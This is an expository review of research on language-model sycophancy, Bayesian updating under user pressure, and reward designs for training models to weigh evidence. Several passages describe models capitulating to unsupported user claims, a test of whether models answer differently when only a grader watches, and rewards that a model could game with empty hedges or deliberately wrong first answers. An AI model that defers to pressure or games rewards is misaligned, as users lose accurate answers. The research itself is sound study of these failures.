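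Consistency is also easier to teach. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that small models trained on synthetic texts gradually became more coherent when they continued training on texts they had generated themselves, which added no new information about the world.

Pressure can accidentally greatly reduce the error of a model that underreacts. On questions where Mistral 7B had moved too little on the evidence alone, the user's opinion reduced its typical Bayesian error by 0.36. On questions where it had moved too far, the opinion increased the error by 0.08. Over all questions, the error fell slightly, by 0.03. The same breakdown shows a weakness in BayesSFT. In the five-reply test, the error that pressure added on questions where the model had already moved too far grew from 0.14 before training to 0.22 afterwards.

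Atwell and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities without training the model. They had outcomes only for the priors, the model's first estimates, so they calibrated those with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. They then applied the correction to the posterior by odds scaling, which multiplies the posterior odds by the calibrated prior odds divided by the original prior odds. Suppose a model's probability starts at 0.97 and falls to 0.915 after it reads the almanac, and calibration lowers the prior to 0.80. The prior odds drop from 32.3 to 4, a factor of 0.124. The same factor lowers the posterior odds from 10.8 to 1.33, a probability of 0.57.

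Calibrating only the first estimate increased the Bayesian error, because it changed the target but not the reported posterior. Scaling both the estimate and the posterior reduced the error. However, odds scaling adds the same amount to the log-odds of the target and of the report, so the gap between them stays the same. It can therefore correct a bad starting probability, but not capitulation or stubbornness. A model that treats the almanac as 9 to 1 evidence is still off by 1.1 in log-odds after scaling. Consistent with this, Llama 3.2 3B's average response to the user's opinion was 0.551 before the correction and 0.545 after it.

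### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Training targets from a simulator avoid the problem of bad likelihoods. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) uses a simulator of flight booking. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It assigns every user the same probability at the start and updates these probabilities after each choice. Its accuracy on new sets of flights is 58% after one round and 81% after five.

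The accuracy of untrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed at 36 to 38% throughout, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers fine-tuned three of these models on example conversations with recommendations from either the Bayesian Assistant or an oracle that always knew the right flight. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the last round for the untrained model, the model trained on the oracle and the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant, in that order.

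| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (trained) | 37, 61, 76 | 38, 62, 75 | 37, 53, 68 |
| Hotels (new) | 37, 53, 66 | 41, 56, 65 | 36, 48, 59 |
| Web shopping (new) | 54, 61, 73 | 59, 63, 70 | 43, 66, 69 |

The Bayesian Assistant was the better teacher in all nine comparisons, although it still picks the wrong flight 42% of the time after one round.

The trained models could also report part of what they had inferred. When the simulated user asked them to rate a preference from 1 to 5, their ratings predicted the user's choices much better than the untrained models' ratings did. The training examples had contained only recommendations, which makes this result relevant to stated confidence.

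With 500 real people as users, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant again improved from round to round, and they outperformed both the models trained on true answers and the Bayesian Assistant. People did not always choose according to their stated preferences, although the Bayesian Assistant was built on the assumption that they would. An exact posterior is therefore the right target only if the assumptions behind it are right. A developer who wrote "the almanac is right 75% of the time" into every training example could have the same problem if that figure were wrong for real almanacs.

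### Why educated guesses beat true answers

Suppose a user's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the shortest. The assistant can't yet tell whether the user cares about price or duration. If the next round offers a cheap slow flight and an expensive fast one, the oracle picks whichever the user prefers, so the same evidence leads to different recommendations for different users. Training on these true answers therefore adds the same noise as scoring probabilities against single outcomes. The Bayesian Assistant instead recommends the flight that the evidence supports.

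*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. The Bayesian-trained version's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61 against 0.30).

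The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict the Bayesian Assistant's belief about the user from the language model's internal activations. The probes recovered this belief from both versions of the model, but more accurately from the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, the researchers also inserted activations that represented a preference, such as one for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained version got this right 77% of the time, and the other version 52%, which is about chance.

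Part of the difference is in the models' beliefs about the user. Inserting the Bayesian-trained version's activations into the version trained on true answers raised the latter's score from 52% to 61%, still well short of the Bayesian-trained version's 77%. The rest of the difference seems to be in how the models use their beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's decision formula, agreement rose by 9 points for the version trained on true answers and only 2 for the Bayesian-trained version, so the version trained on true answers had inferred more about the user than its recommendations reflected.

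The training data for both versions included recommended flights but no probabilities. Both versions assigned a higher probability to their choice than the Bayesian Assistant did. Imitating choices also has the same weakness as rewarding flips, because the choice doesn't change when the almanac should lower a model's probability from 0.80 to 0.57. Choices on many questions, some starting close to even odds, would give some information about the size of the update, but rewarding the probability itself is more direct.

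### Rewarding distance from an exact posterior

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If the model reports q and the exact posterior is p*, the reward is 1 − (q − p*)². Unlike the RLCR reward, it does not depend on chance, because the researchers know p* for every question.

Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO in three domains, with a separate set of added weights for each. In the first, the model reads a table of 300 past cases with five yes-or-no features and estimates the probability of a positive result for a new case. In the second, it reads a description of the weather and estimates the probability of severe hail. In the third, it reads a clinical note and estimates the probability of a respiratory infection. For the last two, the exact answer comes from a network of known probabilities designed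 by experts.

The mean squared distance from the exact posterior fell by 0.072 for the tables, 0.130 for the weather and 0.089 for the clinical notes. The untrained model must have been far off, with a typical error of at least √0.130, or 0.36, on the weather questions. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to state much better probabilities, even when the evidence is ordinary prose. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly similar effects.

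Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model acts on its improved probabilities. They asked it for decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning given the stated losses from a false alarm and a missed storm. They measured regret, the extra expected loss compared with the best decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the regret comes from wrong probabilities, and the rest from decisions that don't fit the probabilities the model reports. The table shows how four kinds of training changed the regret on the weather questions, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

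| What the reward scored | Regret from wrong probabilities | Total, decision asked separately | Total, decision asked after the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Rewarding the model's stated probabilities improved them, but its decisions barely improved when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. When the model had just written its probability, its decisions improved nearly as much as its probabilities. Training on decisions made the model's decisions much better but hardly changed its stated probabilities, so it had probably learned a shortcut from evidence to action.

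The first row supports the earlier worry that training might change the probabilities a model reports more than the decisions it makes. To reduce this risk, a developer can have the model write its probability before it decides, or train it partly on probabilities and partly on decisions. Training on both improved both in all three domains, whichever way the researchers asked.

Current large models need less help with the arithmetic. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no errors that added to its regret on tables with at most one feature. On tables with five features, wrong probabilities accounted for 0.017 of its total regret of 0.021.

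### Rewarding the next action

Training can also use an exact posterior to shape a model's behaviour without scoring its stated beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look for evidence and must decide when they have enough to answer. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts them one at a time. Before each action, it writes down which answers are still possible. Depending on the model and the game, untrained models ignored their notes and answered on 3 to 68% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the notes still listed several possibilities.

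During training, the simulator calculates the exact posterior at every turn, and a teacher program uses it to look ahead and assign a probability to each possible action. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigned to it. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0. Guessing cup 4 scores −7.42 even when the cylinder is there, so lucky guesses aren't rewarded.

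The researchers trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three sets of tasks, whereas training with GRPO that rewarded only the final answer lowered it by 1.0 point. When the evidence was insufficient and their notes listed several answers, the trained agents committed to an answer on at most 2.2% of turns. They did better because they kept looking until their notes listed only one answer. Their notes were not consistently more accurate over all turns, and with equal evidence their answers were not right more often.

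A variant also rewarded the notes. It assigned equal probability to each answer in a list of possible answers and computed a log score for this distribution against the exact posterior. It added a penalty for listing answers that the evidence had ruled out, and a larger term for the action that the list implied. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent, with the same amount of training data in each run.

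| What the reward scored | New rounds of the training games | New visual puzzles | New kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and notes | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Notes | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

When the notes were rewarded too, they listed exactly the right possibilities on 57% of turns in the training games, compared with 39% when only the action was rewarded. But the agent then relied too heavily on its notes. When they named a single answer, it committed on 98% of turns where the evidence agreed and 95% of turns where several answers were still possible. Without the reward for notes, it committed on 83% and 44% of such turns.

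Sin and colleagues found the same gap between belief and action as Sun and colleagues, and rewarding the belief alone again failed to close it. But their result is weaker evidence about stated probabilities, because a list of possible answers cannot express a probability such as 0.57, the log score had only a small weight in the reward, and the run that scored only the notes also dropped a rule that screened out bad actions.

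### How far the skill carries over

Results conflict on whether this training transfers to other tasks. The models trained on flights improved at recommending hotels and shirts, and the cup-lifting agents improved at kitchen tasks for which nobody had calculated a posterior. But *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) found almost no transfer.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses the most informative question and updates its beliefs after each answer. The tasks were working out hidden logic circuits, learning a user's taste in films and guessing a secret word. Training on the circuit task raised the share of puzzles the model solved completely from 0 to 93%, and training on the word task cut the average number of guesses per word from 32 to 3.4. The researchers also trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on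 the third. Success on the third task was about the same as before training in all three combinations, though training did some harm in one of them.

The difference may lie in how similar the tasks were. The flight, hotel and shirt tasks all require the model to infer what someone likes from what they choose, in nearly the same format. The circuit and secret-word tasks share only the abstract rule for updating. Sun and colleagues found only narrow transfer, to costs left out of training and to a third option of deferring the decision, and left transfer between domains to future work. A developer can therefore expect a model trained on almanacs to handle other sources whose accuracy is stated, but can't assume that it will be able to weigh a calculation or an eyewitness report.

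Training the model to write out its beliefs helped when the final decision required reasoning. In the film task, the model found the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time when trained only on the program's questions and recommendation, and 34.5% when also trained to write out its estimate of the user's taste. In the circuit task, this made no difference, because the answers to the questions already gave most of the solution.

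A model that writes down its beliefs can also fail to recover from a mistake in them. In about 2% of the word games, the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated one guess until it ran out of turns. Crossing a word off amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and no finite likelihood ratio can raise zero odds. A model that learns to answer one challenge with a probability of 0 or 1 cannot consistently revise it when the next challenge brings better evidence, so training examples should use those values only for claims that are certain.

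A more exact teacher did not always produce a better model. On the circuits, Li and colleagues compared a teacher using exact Bayesian inference with one using a close approximation. Both teachers solved every puzzle, but models that imitated only their actions solved 64% after learning from the exact teacher and 92% after learning from the approximate one. The researchers suspect that the exact teacher's questions were harder to predict, but they have only one training run for each condition.

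### The combination that nobody has tested

None of these studies applies a proper scoring rule to a model's probabilities both before and after a user challenges its answer, though each supplies part of such an experiment.

| Study | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Atwell and colleagues | A user's opinion, with neutral and third-party controls | Exact targets and a score for the first report |
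| Qiu and colleagues | Updates over several rounds, with transfer to new tasks | A reward on stated probabilities |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Evidence that training changed the beliefs a model acts on | A user who disagrees |
| Sun and colleagues | A proper reward based on exact posteriors | A first report, and evidence that arrives later |
| Sin and colleagues | A reward at every turn for acting on the evidence | Graded probabilities |
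| Li and colleagues | Written beliefs that the model updates after each answer | A reward on those beliefs, and transfer |

Igoe and colleagues did similar work when they used the Brier score to reward forecasts about biology experiments, but their evidence came from laboratory results rather than from a user disputing an answer.

A developer could build the missing experiment from these parts. A program would invent pairs of towns with a known probability p₀ that the first is larger, and the model would report its estimate, q₀. A simulated user would then send pressure without evidence, an almanac's report or a census document, chosen without regard to q₀ or to which town is larger. The program would calculate the updated probability p₁, the model would report a new estimate q₁, and the reward would be −(q₀ − p₀)² − (q₁ − p₁)². Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model with 8 billion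 parameters could learn to report these probabilities. The developer would need to use several kinds of evidence, and hold at least one back for the test, to keep the model from learning only the format.

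## Training against giving in without making the model stubborn

Training a model only on challenges it should ignore can also teach it to ignore evidence. Ma and colleagues measured this effect by training models to resist pressure and then showing them evidence that their answers were wrong.

### What training against pressure removes

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and places (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and mathematical word problems (AQuA). If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model gave up under pressure. The correction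 rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after the user supplied the note.

Before training, the models' average yielding rates ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama 3.2 3B, and their correction rates ranged from 54% to 64%. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on examples of keeping right answers under pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

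| Training examples | Rate | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | Yielding | −26.6 | −41.9 | −32.9 | −25.9 |
| Resisting pressure | Correction | +0.1 | +9.6 | −53.7 | −18.3 |
| Accepting evidence | Yielding | +20.7 | −26.4 | +4.2 | +11.7 |
| Accepting evidence | Correction | +7.8 | +11.5 | −12.5 | +15.0 |
| Both | Yielding | −20.8 | −46.9 | −26.4 | +11.1 |
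| Both | Correction | +11.9 | +13.5 | +0.9 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure reduced correction more than it increased resistance. Correction fell by 53.7 points when the note was unattributed and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as an opinion ("I think ..."). On PopQA, the same training improved both resistance and correction, so the trade-off is common but not universal. Across all the models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it worsened at least one measure of correction. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded before the training and yielded more often after it.

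Training on both kinds of example helped a lot. For Llama 3.1, it removed the damage on EX-FEVER and left a trade-off only on AQuA. Trade-offs remained on two of the four question sets for Llama 3.2, one for Gemma 3 4B, and three for Qwen3. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone left a similar number of trade-offs, so DPO itself is unlikely to be the cause.

The drop in corrections on EX-FEVER probably overstates how much less the model used evidence after training. On the calibration half of the data, untrained Llama 3.1 gave up 91% of its right answers under pressure alone and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after reading the note. With only two possible answers, a model that switches whenever anybody replies will correct nearly all its mistakes, whether or not it reads the note. Some of the lost corrections may have been that kind of switching. Applying pressure without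 a note after wrong answers as well would distinguish such switching from use of the evidence.

A related weakness is that, in the training data, pressure always follows a right answer, while evidence always follows a wrong one and always supports the truth. A model can therefore do well without judging how good a note is, by keeping its answer after "Are you sure?" and changing it after "Here is a reference note".

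### The same disagreement as evidence and as pressure

In a test like this, the pressure and the evidence also differ in wording, length and tone. Yang and Yeung (2026) removed that difference in *Resist and Update*. Each puzzle in their Bayesian-witness benchmark has two possible states, equally likely at the start. The model reads signals with stated likelihood ratios, so a program can compute the exact posterior by adding the log-odds. A user whose reliability is given in the prompt then disagrees with the model. The same sentence is evidence if the user is usually right, but only pressure if the user is right half the time.

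The table shows how often two untrained models changed their answers.

| What changed in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0% | 0% |
| Insistent pressure | 77% | 91% |
| An opposing user who is right half the time | 54% | 92% |
| An opposing expert | 60% | 92% |
| Signals that point the other way | 98% | 92% |

Both models handled the signals well. After the signals reversed, their stated confidence was on average within 0.03 of the exact posterior. They made much less use of the user's reliability. The 7B model gave up its answer almost as often for a user who answered by coin toss as for an expert, and the 3B model made no distinction between them. Measuring the flip rate on ordinary questions would not have revealed this, because nobody would have known which disagreements deserved a response.

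Yang and Yeung then fine-tuned the 7B model only to resist pressure. Before training, it had resisted 28% of the time. Afterward, it kept its answer under pressure in every test, including three families of phrasing that it had not seen in training. But it also followed real evidence in only 1% of cases, down from 88%. This is a cleaner example of the trade-off than the one on EX-FEVER, because the untrained model had clearly been using the evidence.

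When they trained the model with explicit examples of each aim, it could meet both on puzzles like those in training. They give no scores for this version and report signs that it had memorised the templates. This result is therefore weak evidence that joint training teaches a model to weigh a source, though it does show that the model's architecture doesn't prevent it from meeting both aims.

### Why the two behaviours move together

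One explanation is that yielding and updating rely on many of the same internal components. For each behaviour, Ma and colleagues ranked a model's components by how much they contributed to shifting its preference between the right answer and a wrong one. Depending on the model and question set, the 50 highest-ranked neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating had 38 to 90% of their members in common, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Pressure and evidence also changed the model's activations in similar directions on average, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

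However, both measurements compare a conversation with a second message to one without. Components that respond to any second message would appear on both lists, so the overlap may partly reflect the longer conversation. A conversation with a neutral second message would have been a better baseline.

Shapira and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the models and measured the effect. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that supported giving in to users, using no examples of evidence from other sources, and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million. The models then gave in less often and lost little of their general ability, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in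 the first set. When they searched using plain factual recall instead, the overlap with the first set was about 1%.

The table shows how far Llama moved, in log-odds, towards an answer that somebody asserted.

| Asserted answer | Speaker | Before removing the weights | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | User, without support | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Wrong | Source described as reliable | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Right | User, without support | 5.91 | 2.95 |
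| Right | Source described as reliable | 6.14 | 2.86 |

Evidence of about 270 to 1 would warrant a shift of 5.59 in log-odds, but the model shifted that much because a user had written something like "I believe the answer is B". Some of the reliable sources had a stated accuracy of 90%, which on a four-option question warrants 27 to 1, or 3.3 in log-odds. Llama's response to the reliable sources was therefore about twice as large as it should have been, and removing the weights brought it down to roughly the right size. Counting flips would treat this whole reduction as lost updating, although some of it was a correction. The real harm is that the model became worse at distinguishing who was speaking, as the gap between the reliable source and the unsupported user shrank from 0.90 to 0.25 for wrong answers and vanished for right ones.

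### Seeking approval or overweighting what users write

Sycophancy is usually explained as approval-seeking that models learn from preference training. Shapira and colleagues instead attribute it to models giving the user's assertion too much weight. A developer needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth. An approval-seeking model may already have the right probability internally but report a different one. If the model is overweighting the assertion, the probability itself is wrong, and a reward has to correct how much weight the model gives the assertion.

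They gave four frontier models difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an added claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The questions have up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time provides some evidence. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. Both results fit the overweighting account. One of Ma and colleagues' results also fits it. Their untrained models made 7 to 15 points fewer corrections when the user presented the reference note as an opinion. If the main cause were a tendency to please the user, the models would have made more corrections in that case.

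The most direct test varied who would see the answer. The model was told either that the user would read its reply or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A separate task tested whether the models could use information about the audience at all, by having them choose between two options whose value depended on who received the reply.

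This is good evidence against the idea that models flatter users strategically, from one conversation to the next, but weaker evidence about where the habit came from. Preference training could have taught a model to overweight what users write, a habit that would persist when no user is watching. Models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party, so the user has some special influence. Evidence from models without preference training is mixed. Yao and colleagues note that Ethan Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce it. The two accounts are compatible if one describes the cause and the other the resulting behaviour.

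On either account, a model with a low sycophancy score may still be stubborn. As noted earlier, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' answers 21% of the time and credible sources' answers 27% of the time, a gap of only 6 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%, a gap of 20 points. Opus 5 was much harder to move, but by this measure it distinguished less between the two kinds of speaker. It may simply have been surer of its first answers. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without a system prompt that warned against agreeing with users. The prompts never mentioned other sources, yet the models adopted both users' and sources' answers less often. In the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

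### A reward for each kind of mistake

An obvious remedy is to use separate reward terms. The simplest version has one for keeping an answer under pressure and one for changing it when the evidence warrants it. *ReCrit* (2026) extends this to the four possible outcomes when a model reviews its first answer to a scientific question. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

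The weights determine how much evidence the model needs before it should switch. Suppose there are two options and, after the challenge, the first answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is 0.6p − 0.1(1−p) for keeping it and (1−p) − p for switching. These are equal at p = 0.41, so the model does best by keeping any answer above that probability, even if the other option is more likely. The reward therefore encourages slight stubbornness. *ReCrit* defends unequal weights by arguing that a reward for the final answer alone cannot favour corrections without also encouraging needless changes. But for a fixed first answer, a reward of 1 for ending on the right option already makes switching worthwhile exactly when p is below 0.5. Unequal weights may still make training faster or more stable.

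If the same reward also trained the first answer, it would encourage the model to start with a wrong answer, as any reward for improvement would. A model that could answer correctly from the start would receive 1 for giving a wrong answer and then correcting it, but only 0.6 for being right throughout.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a reward with five terms. Each of their 800 training groups contains a question, an opinion and two opposing pieces of evidence. In one group, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One piece of evidence is a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better, and the other is a study in which such schemes reduced the supply of labour. The user always argues for the income, as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate who is certain of it.

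Before training, the model answers the question once with each of the two pieces of evidence and no pressure. These replies are the baselines. A separate language model compares texts and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In the table, b is the baseline reply for the evidence in the prompt, y is the new reply, and o is the user's opinion.

| Term | Formula | When it applies |
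|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − contradict(b, y) | Always |
| Context fidelity | entail(b, y) | Always |
| Position consistency | entail(b, y) − contradict(b, y) | When the evidence opposes the user |
| Factual correctness | entail(b, y) | Mathematics and physics |
| Generic agreement (subtracted) | hedge(y) + entail(o, y) | Always |

Pressure resistance gives the full reward to any reply that does not contradict the baseline. Since the baseline changes with the evidence, a model can't earn the reward by sticking to one opinion. But it can earn it with an empty reply, such as a remark that basic income is a much-discussed policy. Context fidelity gives no reward for such a reply and rewards taking the baseline's position. Position consistency adds a further reward in the hardest cases, where the evidence conflicts with the user's opinion, and becomes negative if the reply sides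 with the user. Factual correctness ties the reward to the right answer when a question has only one. The last term penalizes non-committal phrases and endorsements of the user's opinion.

The five terms overlap. Factual correctness has the same formula as context fidelity, so adding it only increases the weight on that formula. The first four terms all depend on the same two probabilities, that the baseline entails the reply and that it contradicts the reply. The subtracted term penalizes the model for endorsing the user's opinion even when the evidence supports it, as when the model reads about the Finnish trial and agrees with the user. Whether agreeing still earns the higher reward depends on the weights.

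### What the five-term reward achieved

Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the baseline replies and then trained it with GRPO. The clearest results come from SycophancyEval, a public test with forms of pressure not used in training. When a question came with a suggested wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B followed the suggestion 71.5% of the time before training and 55% after. Four other models improved by 16 to 17 points. Models that had rarely given in to "are you sure?" did so up to 4 points less often after training.

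The training carried over to some disguised pressure, such as when a user reports what a professor said. On questions of opinion, it did not help when the pressure came from the user's emotional investment, such as when the user had defended a position for years. It also did not reduce the model's habits of accepting the way a user frames a problem and siding with a user in a moral dispute.

Removing the terms one at a time showed what each contributed. Without the pressure resistance term, Llama 3.1's replies differed about five times as much between mild and strong pressure. Without the agreement penalty, a score that adds up hedging and endorsement of the user's opinion rose from 0 to 0.29.

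There is less support for the idea that the trained models still use evidence. SycophancyEval's suggestions were wrong, so a stubborn model would do well on it. The study's own measure of faithfulness to the evidence doubled for Llama 3.1, from 0.09 to 0.18, but the measure gave strange results when the researchers checked it on artificial replies. Replies that always endorsed the user scored 0.75, and replies that ignored the pressure entirely scored 0.001. In an appendix, the researchers interpret a high score as a sign that the model ignores the evidence, the reverse of their interpretation in the main text. The trained Llama 3.1 also has identical scores, to four decimal places, for factual questions and questions of opinion, which suggests a mistake in the results table. So it is unclear whether five terms avoid the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found.

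### Penalising hedges

The penalty on hedging is reasonable. In an early run without a minimum length, the model's replies shrank to short, non-committal sentences that scored about equally, and learning stopped. Mohsin and colleagues had also chosen evidence that pointed clearly one way, so a reply such as "the evidence is mixed" was evasive.

The same penalty is a problem for graded updating. After the almanac in the two-town example, the model should report 0.57, or something like "the first town is still slightly more likely, but the sources disagree". A detector that looks for non-committal phrases would probably flag this reply, and the comparison model would find that it neither entails nor contradicts a firm statement about either town. The baseline replies make this worse, because the prompt that produced them required a clear position in the first sentence. The reward is therefore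 highest for a confident reply, and a model trained on it would learn to switch from one firm position to another without expressing intermediate confidence.

The size of this effect on stated probabilities is unknown, because the study did not collect any. But the penalty seems to act mostly on hedging. In the check with artificial replies, replies that endorsed the user's opinion every time scored only 0.008 on the measure of hedging and endorsement, so the measure barely detects endorsement. The rise to 0.29 without the penalty must therefore have come mainly from hedging phrases.

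Scoring the stated probability can discourage evasion without this side effect. Under the Brier score, a model that always answers 0.50 receives an extra penalty of 0.09 after bare pressure, where it should say 0.80, and 0.11 after the census document, where it should say 0.17. After the almanac, the extra penalty is only 0.005. The extra penalty is large when the evidence is clear and almost disappears when the evidence is balanced. The developer can drop the phrase detector and let the model use whatever words fit its number.

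### Can one graded score avoid the trade-off?

One plausible argument is that the trade-off comes from scoring answers and would disappear under a proper scoring rule, which penalises errors in both directions. Under such a rule, a model that learned to stay at 0.80 whatever it read would receive a large penalty whenever the census document appeared.

This holds only if the model can tell the challenges apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a confidence of 0.80, and half of the challenges in training are "are you sure?" while the other half are census documents that contradict the answer. The question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the documents have a ratio of 20 against the answer, so the model should report 0.80 after the question and 0.17 after a document. A model that cannot distinguish the two has to give the same report after both. Its original answer is right in 80% of the cases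 with the question and 17% of those with a document, or 48% overall, so its best single report is 0.48.

This reported confidence is badly wrong after either challenge. In log-odds, the model falls by about 1.5 each time, as if every challenge were evidence of 4.3 to 1. It therefore capitulates after "are you sure?", which warrants no fall, and is stubborn after the census document, which warrants a fall of 3.0. The average extra Brier penalty is 0.100, half the penalty for always staying at 0.80. The score is still working as intended, because this policy has the lowest average penalty available to a model that can't tell evidence from pressure.

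A proper score also rewards the model for learning to tell the two kinds of challenge apart. The next table assumes that the model classifies each kind correctly with the same probability, then reports the best confidence for the kind it identified.

| Challenges recognised correctly | Report if it looks like pressure | Report if it looks like evidence | Average extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.100 |
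| 80% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.064 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0 |

Even at 80%, the model lowers its confidence by 13 points when it believes, usually correctly, that it has read mere pressure. This is the right response, because the model can't be sure the message is only pressure. A developer who saw the drop might blame the reward and add a penalty for lowering confidence under pressure. The penalty would make the model more stubborn without making it better at recognizing pressure.

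The compromise also depends on the mixture of challenges. The best single report is 0.74 if 90% of them are bare pressure and 0.23 if only 10% are. A model trained on the 90% mixture would look admirably firm in a test that contained only pressure. In the extreme case of training on pressure alone, the best report is always 0.80, which fits what happened when Yang and Yeung trained only for resistance.

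A two-term reward for answers handles the same situation worse. Suppose it gives 1 for keeping the answer after bare pressure and 1 for changing it after the census document. On an equal mixture, a model that cannot distinguish the two cases averages 0.5 whether it always keeps its answer, always changes it or chooses at random. If pressure is slightly more common, or the developer gives its term slightly more weight, the best policy is never to change. If the imbalance favors the document, the best policy is always to change. With the Brier score, the best confidence to report at least shifts smoothly between the two extremes as the balance changes.

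The larger advantage of the graded score appears with weaker evidence. A reward for answers alone gives a model no incentive to distinguish bare pressure from the almanac. Under the Brier score, a model that confuses them on an equal mixture reports a confidence of 0.69 and receives an extra penalty of 0.013 on average. This incentive is about an eighth as strong as the one for distinguishing pressure from the census document, so a model will probably learn that coarser distinction much earlier.

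### Learning to tell evidence from pressure

Two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged suggest that models often have the information they need to tell evidence from pressure. Yang and Yeung run the model twice, once on the full prompt and once on a version that keeps the evidence but removes the pressure. They then copy the activations from a few late layers of the second run into the first. On the witness benchmark, this made the 7B model resist pressure and update on evidence in every case.

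But someone has to remove the pressure from the prompt, which means deciding beforehand what counts as evidence. A version of the method that needs no second prompt resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time. The method also works better for answers than for probabilities. Changing the part of the activations linked to confidence moved the model's stated confidence by only 0.05.

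In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a first call to have the model quote the parts of the prompt that apply pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. Then, as the model answers the original prompt, the method reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. They tested this on prompts in which the user favoured one wrong answer and a supplied text supported a different one, neither of which was the model's own answer. Qwen3.5-9B followed the user 22.5% of the time without the method and 5.5% with it, while the share of answers that followed the text rose from 44.0% to 58.2%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers instead adjusted attention to the same number of randomly chosen words.

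This result is evidence against the view that shared machinery makes the trade-off unavoidable. It provides less evidence about whether models update in proportion to a counterargument, because the supplied texts were deliberately false and the benchmark treats following them as a success. A model that believed every document completely would get a perfect score for updating.

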